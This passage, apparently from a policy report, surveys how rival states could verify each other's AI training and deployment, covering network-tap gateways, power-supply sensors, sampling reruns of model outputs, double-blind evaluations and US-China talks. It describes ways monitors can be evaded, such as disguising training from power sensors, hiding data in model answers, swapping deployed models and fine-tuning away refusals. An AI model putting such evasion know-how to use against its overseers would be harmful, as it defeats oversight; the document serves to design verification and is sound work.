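So it matters who does the checking. Ilhan and colleagues propose neutral verification bodies and ways to share factory data without exposing secrets. A neutral body will be hard to set up between the United States and China, because much of the expertise outside the two countries belongs to American partners such as Taiwan and the Netherlands.

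Governments are still working out how to check chips for their own use. In August 2026 the NSA and American defence laboratories published a catalogue of deliberate threats to custom chips and a guide to the lowest of three planned levels of assurance, according to Rambus, which sells chip-security products and so has an interest in promoting such guidance. The United States published this guide only recently, even though it covers chips whose makers generally want to cooperate with it.

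### A data centre that both sides trust

A and B could avoid much of this by trusting a few hundred chips instead of millions. Scher and Thiergart propose rerunning declared work in a mutually trusted data centre, which Shavit's plan also needs. Every party would have to be confident that the building was secure enough to protect A's secrets. B would not need to trust what A's other chips reported about themselves, because it could compare A's records with the rerun's results.

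The centre could be fairly small. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on 16,384 chips, and rerunning 1 per cent of a training run that size would take about 164 chips of the same kind for as long as the original run. Baker and colleagues also envisage small clusters that both sides can physically secure, but list building them as an unsolved problem. Guards from both countries could watch a single hall of this size around the clock, but they could not watch all of A's data centres this way.

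Even so, Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". A would send its training data, code and partly trained models to a place where B's staff worked, and one successful theft could harm A more than the agreement helped it. B would worry that the cluster had been built to approve false records. The two states would have to agree on who supplied and maintained the chips and what happened to broken ones. Scher and Thiergart include these data centres among the projects governments would need to start early.

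The choice of chips also creates a technical problem, because different chips round numbers slightly differently. If A trained a model on Huawei's chips, a rerun on Nvidia's would not match exactly. B would have to allow for small differences, and the more it allowed, the more room A would have to misreport. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* reports that inference can already give bit-for-bit identical results on identical hardware with identical settings. But if B used a cluster of Huawei chips for the rerun, it would again have to trust A's hardware.

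The paper describes two ways around this. B could use A's type of chip without trusting it, but control all the information entering and leaving the cluster. Or B could write software that exactly imitates the arithmetic of A's chips and run it on machines it chooses. Researchers have so far accurately imitated individual parts of Nvidia's chips, but the second approach would require imitating everything a chip does when it runs a model.

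### Doing without a shared processor

Some designs try to avoid any processor that both sides have to trust. They replace it with other assumptions, which the table compares.

| Design | What takes the place of a shared processor | What both sides have to assume instead |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant processors from both blocs | Two processors whose outputs have to match | The enclosure protects the comparison, and the blocs aren't colluding |
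| A gateway on the data centre's outside cables | Each side's own components, which the other side can observe | Nothing leaves the site by another route, and someone can rerun the declared work elsewhere |
| A rerun on A's type of chip | Control of everything that enters and leaves the test cluster | The test cluster has no hidden connection to A |
| Limits on the speed of cables between groups of chips | Connections fast enough for inference but too slow for efficient training across groups | Inspectors can find every cable, and new training methods don't manage with less communication |

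The gateway, which records fingerprints of a data centre's traffic, goes furthest in removing the need for shared trust. A can check that only fingerprints reach B, and B can check that A has not changed them. The complete system has not yet been tested, and the design relies on others to monitor the building physically. Some information could also still get out inside the model's ordinary answers.

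Scher and Thiergart consider speed limits on cables especially promising. In their example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the rest of the data centre. Inspectors would need to see the equipment but not A's code. The limit would hold even if A's chips misreported their activity, because firmware cannot make a connection carry more data than its hardware allows. The limit may become less effective, however, as developers get better at training models across distant sites.

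All four designs shift at least part of what must be checked from the inside of a chip to something larger and easier to inspect, such as a casing, a cable or a building. Inspectors can follow a cable to its end and return a month later to see whether anyone has added another, whereas very few people in the world could find a hidden circuit among billions of transistors. But every design depends on A letting B's inspectors or equipment into a building that A owns.

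## Can devices attached outside the chips do the checking?

If A lets B's equipment into its data centres, B could put network taps on the data cables and analogue sensors on the power supply. B could then collect evidence without relying on self-reported data from A's chips.

The main attraction of external devices is speed. Governments could add taps and sensors to existing data centres, whereas guarantee processors built into AI chips would take years to spread. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, Cankaya aims for a system that governments could install within weeks or months, for less than 10 per cent of the cost of the hardware it monitors and ideally less than 1 per cent.

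### Fingerprints first, originals later

Most published designs for network taps follow the same steps.

1. A tap on each cable into and out of the data centre copies the traffic to a device that computes hashes of it. B receives the hashes and notes when each one arrived, but never receives the traffic.
2. A stores the original traffic, along with the settings that someone would need to repeat the work.
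3. B picks some of the hashes at random.
4. A sends the originals behind those hashes to a protected facility. Computers there confirm that the originals match the hashes, then run the work again.
5. The facility tells B whether the rerun gave the declared result, and nothing else, much like an information barrier for warheads.

A has to commit to a complete record before it knows which parts B will check. If A later replaces a true file with a false one, the new file won't match the hash B already holds.

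The same approach can work for training. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a model, that is, to train a finished model further for a particular purpose. The system divides the model's layers into blocks and records hashes of the results that pass from one block to the next. The customer can later choose some layers and training steps to check. The system first compares the stored results with their hashes to show that nobody has changed them. It then reruns that part of the training to show that the results were correct, because the company could have hashed false ones.

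This system does its reruns inside a trusted execution environment, which can handle the work because each rerun covers only a small region. That may be enough for a customer who doubts a company, but it would not satisfy B if A's own industry had made the processor. B would then need the jointly guarded data centre that Scher and Thiergart propose.

### A gateway that both sides can watch

The basic equipment exists. Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that suppliers already sell optical splitters in volume, and that the German stock exchange uses programmable taps on its trading network. Stock exchanges also have to deal with people who want to hide what they are doing, but those people don't control the building where the taps are installed, as a state that controls the cloud would.

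In a data centre that A owns, B must worry that A will hide messages in innocent-looking traffic, and A must worry that B's device will leak secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, also led by Cankaya, describes a gateway meant to address both concerns. It would sit inside the data centre, between the point where incoming traffic is decrypted and the servers that process it.

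Every data packet has a header, a kind of address label, and the sender can choose some of the numbers in it. Before passing a packet on, the gateway replaces those numbers with random ones. It then releases the packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries little information. To generate the random numbers, each side's device commits to a value before either value is revealed, and the gateway combines the two, so neither side can steer the result.

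The gateway also hashes the contents of the packets and sends the hashes to B along an optical fibre. A splitter on that fibre gives A a copy of everything B receives. A can recompute the hashes from its own stored traffic and confirm that the fibre carries nothing else. B has its own splitter further along, which lets it check that A's equipment has not altered the hashes. The splitters only divide a beam of light, so they contain no processor that either side would have to trust.

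Engineers still have to decide how much traffic each hash should cover. If every packet had its own hash, B would have to store an enormous number of them, but if one hash covered a whole month, B could check it only by repeating a month's work. Each hash also has to cover enough text that B couldn't work out the contents by trying likely guesses. *Network Traffic Hashing*, by Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that is building such devices, leaves open what to hash, from whole packets to only their contents.

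Storage seems affordable even on pessimistic assumptions. For a data centre with 100,000 chips answering users' questions at full speed, the gateway paper estimates that A would have to store about 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). At early 2026 prices, the hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of the data centre. More sensible data formats could reduce the volume by several orders of magnitude.

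### What the gateway leaves to others

The gateway paper sets aside several problems that B would still have to solve.

| Problem outside the gateway's scope | What would have to deal with it |
|---|---|
| A hidden link out of the building | Guards, inspections and sensors for stray signals |
| A way to rerun the sampled work securely | A protected facility and a reliable method of comparison |
| Declared work that breaks the agreement | Tests of the declared models, data and uses |
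| Undeclared data centres | Chip counts, intelligence and human sources |
| Hidden work that sends out almost nothing | Taps between the chips, or an account of the chips' time |

The first row is the most demanding. Cankaya expects continuous monitoring of who enters the data centre and which devices they touch, with sensors for suspicious radio signals and sounds. Inspectors would also check random samples of the equipment. This requires a lot of access, but much of it concerns doors, cables and people. Cankaya would not trust any processor from the other side, even after inspection. Several small devices from different supply chains would compute each hash and compare the answers.

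The gateway also can't remove information that A hides in a model's ordinary answers. The facility has to tolerate small differences when it reruns a model, and A could exploit that tolerance. In the worst case, with 200,000 chips writing answers at full capacity, the paper estimates a leak of about 40 megabits a second, enough to carry a one-terabyte model out of the building in under three days. A gateway that leaked that much could not reliably stop A from getting a secretly trained model out.

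The best remedy would be to make reruns exact, so there would be no differences to tolerate. According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, DeepSeek has released software that does this for a large commercial model, reportedly with little loss of speed. If it also works on other companies' models and chips, the largest known leak in the design would become much smaller.

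Nobody has built the whole gateway yet. The researchers' software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, but the traffic leaving a 100,000-chip data centre could reach about 320,000 megabits a second. Specialised hardware has done similar cleaning at 100,000 megabits a second, and several gateways could share the load, so speed is probably not the main obstacle. The researchers think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. Testing whether the gateway can withstand attacks by a capable intelligence service would take longer.

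### How many records B would have to check

B can't rerun everything, because that would take a second data centre about as large as the first. Suppose A misreports a share *p* of its records and B checks *k* of them at random. The chance that B finds at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In the gateway paper's example, A misreports 0.1 per cent of its records, so *p* is 0.001. Each check has a 99.9 per cent chance of landing on an accurate record. The chance that all 3,200 checks land on accurate records is 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 4 per cent, so B has about a 96 per cent chance of catching A.

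Because the total number of records doesn't appear in the formula, B needs the same 3,200 checks whether A has ten million records or ten billion. This makes sampling practical for very large data centres. Sampling works less well against rarer cheating. If A misreported only 0.01 per cent of its records, 3,200 checks would catch it about 27 per cent of the time, and B would need about 32,000 checks to catch it 96 per cent of the time.

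As with samples of chips, a weak test lowers the odds. If a rerun exposed only half of the false records, the 96 per cent chance would fall to about 80 per cent.

Cankaya argues that random checks favour the verifier, because a state that wants to cheat without leaving the agreement has to evade every one of them.

That is a good argument, but it depends on B being able to show that A cheated. When a rerun fails to match, the cause might be a violation, a software bug or a cosmic ray that changed one bit in memory. The threat of detection will deter A much less if A can always blame a malfunction, but the agreement will collapse under false accusations if B treats every malfunction as a violation. Cankaya wants long testing beforehand to learn which errors are normal, and an agreed procedure in which A discloses more and more until the two sides can settle the cause. The quarrel over CargoScan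 suggests that they would need such a procedure early on.

Sampling can test only what is in the record. If a hidden calculation sends nothing out of the building, B has no hash to pick. The gateway paper argues that enough successful checks would show that the declared work had kept the chips busy, leaving no time for anything else. This is less reassuring if A says that a third of its chips were idle. B would then want an independent way to confirm that they were.

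### Reading the power supply

The current a chip draws depends on what it is doing, and an instrument clamped around its power cable can record the changes. A's software could falsify the chip's own reports of its power use, but not the instrument's readings.

Training leaves a recognisable pattern. In each step, a chip runs data through the model, works out how the weights should change, and then updates them. Inference only runs data through the model. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found that training stands out most because of the weight update.

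Researchers clamped a current probe around the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. Some covered inference and three kinds of training on 17 open-weight models with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters. Others covered 25 other conditions, such as scientific computing and an idle chip. The researchers trained a program to separate AI from other work, and then training from inference. It was right about 97 per cent of the time on models that were not in its training data. It did almost as well with only one in every 256 measurements, so a much slower and cheaper instrument might be enough.

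Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. They caught at least 98 per cent of the attempts after adding a special rule for the hardest disguise. Before they added it, detection had fallen as low as 48 per cent for some models.

Their program had to learn from examples of forbidden work, and A might think of something that wasn't among them. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) uses examples of declared work instead. A declares everything it will run on a chip, and B records the chip's supply current during that work. A monitor then raises an alarm whenever the current doesn't match what B recorded.

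Kimpson recorded the current drawn by one H200 chip for 23.4 hours. The declared work was reading prompts, generating answers and idling. On a separate test day, Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, among the declared work. The monitor detected all 188, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. In a wider set of tests that included five ways of disguising training, it flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the recordings that contained training, but nobody had designed the disguises to defeat this monitor.

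These are strong results for a cheap instrument, but the false-alarm figure is less certain than the detection figure. The chip was idle for almost all of the 8.8 hours and generated answers for less than half an hour. With so little data, the true false-alarm rate during inference could be as high as six an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 11,000 an hour in a data centre with 100,000 chips and a sensor on each, so B would have to find a way to combine the readings.

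An alarm also means only that the chip did something A had not declared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time when the chip did undeclared work unrelated to AI. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to questions rather than an accusation.

### The recording that everything depends on

Kimpson's method depends on the accuracy of the reference recording of declared work, which B has to make on A's chips while A controls what runs on them. Kimpson tested what happens when the reference is wrong. When the reference included no idle time, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle. That would make the monitor useless, but B would notice the fault. A reference that contained forbidden training was more dangerous, because the monitor could miss hidden training without raising any alarm on honest work.

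B would therefore have to witness the recording and be confident about what was running. Kimpson also recommends recording over several days, since a reference from one session flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days. Afterwards, B should occasionally run known training on the chip to check that the monitor still responds. This may not be enough, because a faulty monitor can detect obvious training and still miss training that looks more like the declared work.

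The test setup was also much simpler than a real data centre. It used one chip and one model with 168 million parameters, about 2,400 times fewer than Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. A commercial developer runs many models for customers whose demands change by the hour, and B would need the reference to cover all of that work. Nobody has measured how much longer the recording would take.

### One meter for a whole building

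Sensors on individual chips would also be a lot of equipment to install and guard. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) ask whether B could instead rely on a single meter on the power supply to the whole site.

In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause together to exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. Inference has no shared rhythm because requests arrive and finish at different times. The training rhythm drifts because every step has to wait for the slowest chip, so the researchers used a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave searches that can follow a faint signal as its frequency changes.

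In simulations, the method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings. The meter needed to take only two readings a second. The researchers set the false-alarm rate at 1 per cent, which would mean about three false alarms a day at an honest site that B checked every five minutes. They also tested eight disguises. With a whole day of readings and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent for each run, the most effective disguise still left at least an 87 per cent chance of detection. In small-scale tests, that disguise increased the computing needed to train an equally good model by 93 to 267 per cent.

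All the power readings came from a mathematical model, so the method may do worse on a real site with cooling systems, batteries and faulty equipment. Because it detects training only by the rhythm of power use, other machines with a similar cycle would cause false alarms, and training in which the chips didn't work in step could go undetected. Still, one meter outside the operator's control is much easier to install and inspect than 100,000 probes, and the study gives good reason to try the method on a real data centre.

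### The kind of work and the amount

B would find it much harder to use the same meter to check how much computing A has done, for example to enforce a limit of 10²⁶ operations. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculate in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that, in the worst case, power readings could fail to rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the most the machine could do in the period, even if B had confirmed the number format of the declared work.

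The figure can be above 1 because the researchers measure the machine's capacity in the number format of the declared work, and the machine runs faster in some formats than in others.

To recognise a type of work, B looks at how the readings change over time. To measure the amount of work, it has to convert the total electricity into a number of operations, but the energy used per operation is not fixed. In the researchers' tests on an Nvidia A100, it varied about 25-fold, mainly with the number format. The same total on the meter could therefore come from a small number of energy-intensive operations or a large number that each use less energy.

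A sensor could give B good evidence against hidden training in a hall of chips that A declares is used only for inference. But if A declares a legitimate training run there, the sensor will detect training whether or not the run is larger than A says. B would then need the records and reruns to find out what A had trained and for how long.

The methods can support each other, though. Once B has rerun part of the declared work, it can estimate roughly how much electricity that work should have taken, which leaves less of the total electricity use unexplained. Kimpson and colleagues find that this helps much only if B also knows the chips' clock speed during the work, which no deployable device can yet measure from outside.

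### The first pilots

Two companies are now trying to combine some of these parts. Nearly all the public information about their pilots comes from the companies themselves, and both have an interest in attracting money and partners to the field.

Amodo is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200s. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the pilot combines network taps with DiFR, a method for comparing a model's answers with those of a trusted copy. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (*DiFR*, 2025) designed the method to allow for small numerical differences between reruns. Amodo also has projects on hashing, power analysis, tap design and wiping chips' memory. It wrote its account after leading figures at the major AI developers asked the American government in July 2026 to support tools for pacing AI. The account gives no results from the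 pilot.

The current-sensing experiments have produced the clearest results so far from Amodo's equipment. Amodo hosted the H200 that Gargiulo and Kulp used, and Kimpson also took measurements on an H200 there. Outside researchers designed both studies and released their recordings, so others can check the analysis. Neither study tested the taps or the reruns.

The startup Lucid Computing is working inside a government-funded research institute in Europe that runs computers for domestic users. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a first set-up with two servers, each holding eight Nvidia H100s. It will test claims about where the chips are, how the institute uses them, and which model they have loaded. The evidence includes power readings signed by added hardware, data from a network card that monitors traffic, and the chips' own attestation.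 A device inside the cluster compares this evidence with a signed list of declared jobs.

The project's most useful feature is probably that the institute decides how to attack the system and Lucid doesn't see the plan in advance. The two agreed on rules for publication before testing began, so failures should become public as well as successes. The project will last 18 months.

One of its targets is to estimate computing from power use to within 10 per cent on standard H100 tests. This is compatible with the much looser bound from Kimpson and colleagues, because a standard test involves known work that nobody is trying to conceal. A small error on such a test would be weak evidence of how much A could hide.

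Lucid Computing acknowledges that its sixteen-chip project is much smaller than a frontier cluster, that nobody has worked out how to scale up to 100,000 chips, and that the system can't detect undeclared computing. Lucid also has a separate site for testing power, network and physical checks, but its *ai infra field guide* describes the site as a single cabinet that isn't suitable for measurements on whole clusters.

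Amodo's survey of the field, as Lucid Computing reports it, finds significant progress on the algorithms but much less on turning them into a working system. It rates the security of the rerun servers, confidence in the installation of taps, and physical security as "not on track". Attack tests on reruns have not started. Amodo does this work itself and might want to stress how much remains to be done, but the published experiments support its assessment. Instruments have recognised training on one chip or in a simulation, but none has yet been tested in a building whose owner wanted it to fail.

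## How could deployed models be checked?

Most of the experiments with taps and sensors are designed to detect hidden training. State A could pass all those checks and still break the other half of its announcement by deploying a different model from the one it tested, or by switching off the safeguards the test relied on.

### What a limit on training misses

A model can become more capable after its main training ends. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern models in use, describes several routes. A model can do more computing on each question, for example by reasoning for longer or making many attempts. Developers can connect it to tools, memory and other software so that it works through long tasks as an agent. They can also fine-tune a smaller model that is already below the limit.

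Extra computing on each question can make up for a lot of training. Ansari gives the example of an ability that needs 10²⁶ operations of training if the model answers in one pass, but may need only 10²⁴ if the model can try repeatedly. A developer could then use a hundredth of the training allowed by a 10²⁶ limit and still get the ability that worried the governments. The European, American and British thresholds in the survey all attach duties to training but not to inference.

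According to Aarne and Petrie, small-scale violations of deployment or fine-tuning rules can require only a few compromised chips, so random chip checks would probably miss them.

A developer can also use a model without releasing it. According to a legal analysis that Ansari cites, the EU's AI Act covers most internal use, but nobody has worked out in detail how its duties would apply.

### Three separate claims

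B would want to confirm three things about a model in use:

1. The model that answers is the one that A tested.
2. Its safeguards are switched on.
3. No other model is running on the same machines.

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms on the four-step scale used for chip functions in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, also by Ansari. Here "deployable" means only that a major provider already sells the underlying technology, "near-term" means roughly two or three years of work, and "needs research" means five to ten. The table adds two methods that Ansari doesn't rate.

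| Claim | Method | Ansari's rating | Problem if A is a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tested model is answering | Attestation that a protected processor ran the model | Near-term | A's own industry may hold the keys |
| | A signed certificate for every answer | Needs research | No provider offers it |
| | A mathematical proof for every answer | Needs research | Far too slow for large models |
| | Rerunning a sample of answers | Not rated | Someone other than A must run A's secret weights |
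| The safeguards are on | Filters on the model's answers | Deployable | A can switch them off |
| Nothing else is running | Logs of which parts of a model are active | Near-term | A produces the logs |
| | Energy readings for each request | Speculative | No provider offers them |
| | Sensors on the chips' power supply | Not rated | B needs access to the building |

Fifteen of the 20 mechanisms count as deployable, but that rating mostly assumes a cooperative provider. Against a state that runs the model itself, Ansari finds 17 of the 20 inadequate and none adequate. The other three, which are attestation, signed records of a model's tool use, and limits on how fast customers can send requests, offer partial protection. The rating for request limits may be too high. Ansari bases it on a deployer's need to go through a commercial platform to reach many customers, but in a closed national stack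 that platform also answers to A's government.

The ratings are also mainly one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of them, agreed on five and was one step more cautious about the other two.

The mathematical proofs would suit B best if they were practical, because they show that a stated model produced an answer while keeping its weights secret. Proving a single 2,000-token answer from a fairly small model, with 13 billion parameters, would take about 41 days, based on figures that Karvonen and colleagues cite.

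### Running the answers again

Rerunning a sample of A's recorded answers on a trusted copy of the model A declared takes much less computation. If A had secretly used another model, the copy would usually produce different words.

Even an honest rerun may not match exactly, because computers round numbers as they calculate. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts from the left, it rounds 1.004 down to 1.00 twice and ends with 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.008, which it rounds up to 1.01. An AI chip does billions of such additions, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests it is handling. In one experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, researchers sent the same prompt to a large Chinese model 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, although they had set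 the model to always choose the most likely next token.

Models also usually choose their words partly at random. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so B can reproduce them if A records the seed. For each possible next token, the model calculates

total score = model's score + T × random number

where T, the temperature, sets how much chance matters. The model then writes the token with the highest total. The main method in Karvonen and colleagues' paper, Token-DiFR, repeats this calculation with the same seed and measures

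gap = highest total − total of the token that A's model wrote

The gap is zero if both copies choose the same token. If B's copy gives its top token a score of 8.31 and A's choice 8.30, the gap is 0.01, and rounding could easily explain it. A gap of 2 would be much more suspicious. B averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average from runs it knows were honest. B can do this faster than A wrote the answers, because the trusted copy can process a finished answer all at once instead of one token at a time.

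Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open-weight models with 8 billion to 30 billion parameters. More than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. They then replaced each model with a copy compressed to 4 bits per weight, which is cheaper to run but slightly worse. Token-DiFR distinguished the copies from the originals almost perfectly within 300 tokens, about two or three paragraphs. When they compressed only the model's working memory, detection typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. They also tried a simple disguise, which defeated a cruder statistical test but not Token-DiFR.

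These results are encouraging for B because a compressed copy is very similar to the original, and an entirely different model should be easier to spot. A second version of the method needs only two tokens to detect the 4-bit copy, but the provider has to save small fingerprints of the model's internal calculations. This version can confirm that the model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it.

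Different hardware makes the test less sensitive. Token-DiFR could reliably detect a small change in sampling temperature in the largest model when both sides used the same kind of chip, but not when the researchers accepted honest runs from two generations of Nvidia chip. They did not test Chinese chips, and Huawei and Nvidia chips may well differ more than two Nvidia generations do.

B could avoid the problem by making the rerun exact. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that this is possible without specially written software. Most of the conditions that affect rounding stay fixed while a model is in service. The main exception is the batch size, the number of requests the chips process together, so the rerun has to reproduce that too.

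Any rerun, exact or not, requires the model's weights. Karvonen and colleagues say their methods can't check a provider that keeps its weights secret from the verifier. B would therefore depend on the jointly guarded data centre, which nobody has built yet, to check A's best models.

### Safeguards inside and outside the model

Developers train some safeguards into the weights, for instance by teaching a model to refuse requests for help with weapons. If a rerun shows that the tested weights produced an answer, it also shows that these safeguards were still in place. Fine-tuning can remove them, but it changes the weights, so their hash no longer matches that of the tested weights.

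Other safeguards are separate programs that check a model's inputs or outputs. Rerunning the model can't show whether a filter checked the answer before the user saw it. All four providers in Ansari's survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon) have filters, but built them in four different ways. For example, Amazon sells a configurable layer, while OpenAI offers a free checking service that customers have to call themselves. An agreement that required only "output filtering" would let A decide what that meant.

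Attestation can cover the software that runs a model and the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation), as well as the weights. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft's Azure cloud already offers a confidential inference service with a public list of approved versions of all three, and an outsider can check the service against that list. This is close to what B wants, but B could not rely on the attestation if A's own industry had made the chips.

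### Other work on the same chips

Even if every sampled answer came from the tested model with its filters on, the same chips might have spare capacity to run another model. Kimpson designed the supply-current monitor partly to detect undeclared work that shares a chip with declared inference. The strong results so far are for detecting hidden training, but a second model that only answered questions would probably draw current in a pattern much more like the declared model's.

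A power reading also can't establish that the declared work took place. Kimpson and colleagues assume that it did when they calculate how much hidden computing a meter could miss, and they leave confirming it to methods such as rerunning the work. B would therefore need reruns as well as sensors.

Software can also classify the work running in a cloud from the company's own records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from data such as power and network use. The operator was cooperating in those cases, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on an operator that wasn't.

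Scher and Thiergart point out that many rules about deployment require a verifier to know about and monitor every running copy of a model. Their most promising suggestion is to secure the weights so well that they never leave one data centre, and to watch that data centre closely. This would make the problem much smaller, but developers could no longer serve large numbers of customers from many sites at once, as they normally do.

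### A secret model and a secret test

All of this assumes that there was an authentic test. Scher and Thiergart list three difficulties in evaluating a rival's model: confirming that it is the right model, keeping both sides' secrets, and having a test that measures something useful. A won't want to hand over the weights, and B won't want to hand over its questions, because A could train the model on them or learn from them what B knows about dangerous weapons.

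Google DeepMind announced a way round this in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares the usual arrangement to an exam in which the student might have seen the questions. In the pilot, two outside organisations, the government-backed Singapore AI Safety Institute and AVERI, an American research institute that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure, which runs roughly as follows.

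1. One side rents a machine with a trusted execution environment. It can switch the machine off but has no other special power over it.
2. Each side asks the machine for a signed report of its software and checks the report against what it expects.
3. The developer sends in the encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions.
4. Each side reviews the code that the other wants to run. It can black out secret passages if the machine confirms that they use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
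5. Once both sides approve, the machine runs the test, releases the result to whichever side they agreed on, and shuts down.

AVERI's questions came from a set that the benchmarking group MLCommons had never shown to any model. They covered subjects such as biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Google could not see the questions or the answers, and neither evaluator could see the weights, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, an account by OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software. Anthropic and Britain's AI institute tried an earlier version in 2024, but only with a public model and public questions. NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations of the same kind.

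The 2026 pilot was a considerable step because it protected real secrets on both sides. The protected mode adds less than 5 per cent to the computing required, and Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the technology. But they describe several places where the evaluators had to trust Google. The engineers could not rebuild Gemini's software entirely from open-source parts, so some of the code stayed hidden and outside the approved list, which AVERI knew and accepted. Google's services also signed and checked the attestation, on a machine in Google's own cloud.

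AVERI could reasonably accept this because its main worry was that questions might leak into later training, perhaps by accident. Trask and colleagues say the protection depends on the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer not colluding, and B could not count on that in a closed national stack. The procedure might still work between rivals on a machine that they guarded together. The pilot used a single Nvidia H100, so a test of this size would need very little equipment. The largest models would need a protected cluster, which Trask and colleagues give as their next step.

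The pilot's machine shuts down after the test, so nothing in the procedure shows that the tested model is the one the public later uses. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that can show this. A protected machine publishes a signed record linking the score to hashes of the model and the test. When the developer later puts a model into service, another protected machine runs it only if its hash matches the one in the record. With each answer, the user receives a signed statement that identifies the model that wrote it and gives that model's score.

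The prototype ran a small version of Meta's Llama on ordinary processors at only 1.8 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an AI chip without the protection. The Google pilot suggests that newer chips largely remove this slowdown. Trust is a harder problem. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on several companies' hardware, so that each party can rely on the result from the hardware it trusts. A and B could each rely on their own side's machine, but the weights and the questions would then be inside both machines, and a weakness in either would expose them.

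### Public, open and hidden models

How much of this B could use depends on how A deploys the model.

| Setting | Is it the tested model? | Are the safeguards on? | Is anything else running? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public service with secret weights | Only if A allows trusted reruns or attestation | B can test the version it is offered | Unknown without equipment on site |
| Open weights | Yes, if A tested the published weights | Anyone can remove them from a downloaded copy | Unknown without equipment on site |
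| Internal or military use | Unknown without access | Unknown without access | Unknown without access |

If the service is public, B's testers can open an account and check whether the model refuses what it should. But the service they test may not be the one A's own agencies use. If their scores differ from A's, they can't conclude that A swapped the model, because the difference may come from the test method. UK AISI, which took part in joint tests of AI agents with Singapore's institute and others, notes that earlier exercises found that small changes in method can greatly change the results. A provider's records also don't establish where the work was done. Ansari notes that they show which region received and routed a request, but not which chips answered it.

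Open weights give B by far the best view of a model. B can run any test it likes on its own machines without telling A. It can also check companies that offer the model as a service. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues checked five providers of a small Llama model. Two gave answers consistent with the settings they advertised. Answers from the other three differed more, but two were using an older conversation format, which probably explained much of the difference. Open weights weaken the claim about safeguards most, because a user who downloads the weights can fine-tune the refusals away and run the model without any filter.

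If a developer used a model only internally, B could not open an account or download the weights. The technical methods don't require a public release, so the developer could in principle log its own staff's requests, as it would a customer's, so that they could be sampled and rerun. A would have to agree that the rules covered internal use, declare the machines involved and let B's equipment in. The staff's requests would also be much more sensitive than a customer's, because they would describe the developer's next experiments.

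Military use adds secrets that A would be even less willing to send to a shared facility, such as targets, plans and the weaknesses of its forces. B might still get evidence that a civilian data centre was running only its declared models. That evidence would not cover a copy of the weights on a military network elsewhere. Running a finished model may also take so few chips that neither satellites nor a count of missing chips would reveal the copy.

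## Would rival states agree to be checked?

Almost every way of checking AI developers in a state that controls the chips, the cloud and the models needs that state's consent at some point, whether the verifier wants to clamp a sensor around a power cable or rerun a model. So far, the United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other about serious incidents, but nothing they have published gives either the right to check what the other does.

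### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping decided to start official talks on AI in November 2023, and their delegations met in Geneva the following May, according to a history by Fudan University in Shanghai. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the Geneva meeting a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

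Donald Trump and Xi Jinping revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) reports that a few days later Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, said the two leading AI powers needed to work together. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side in September in what *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) describes as the first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office.

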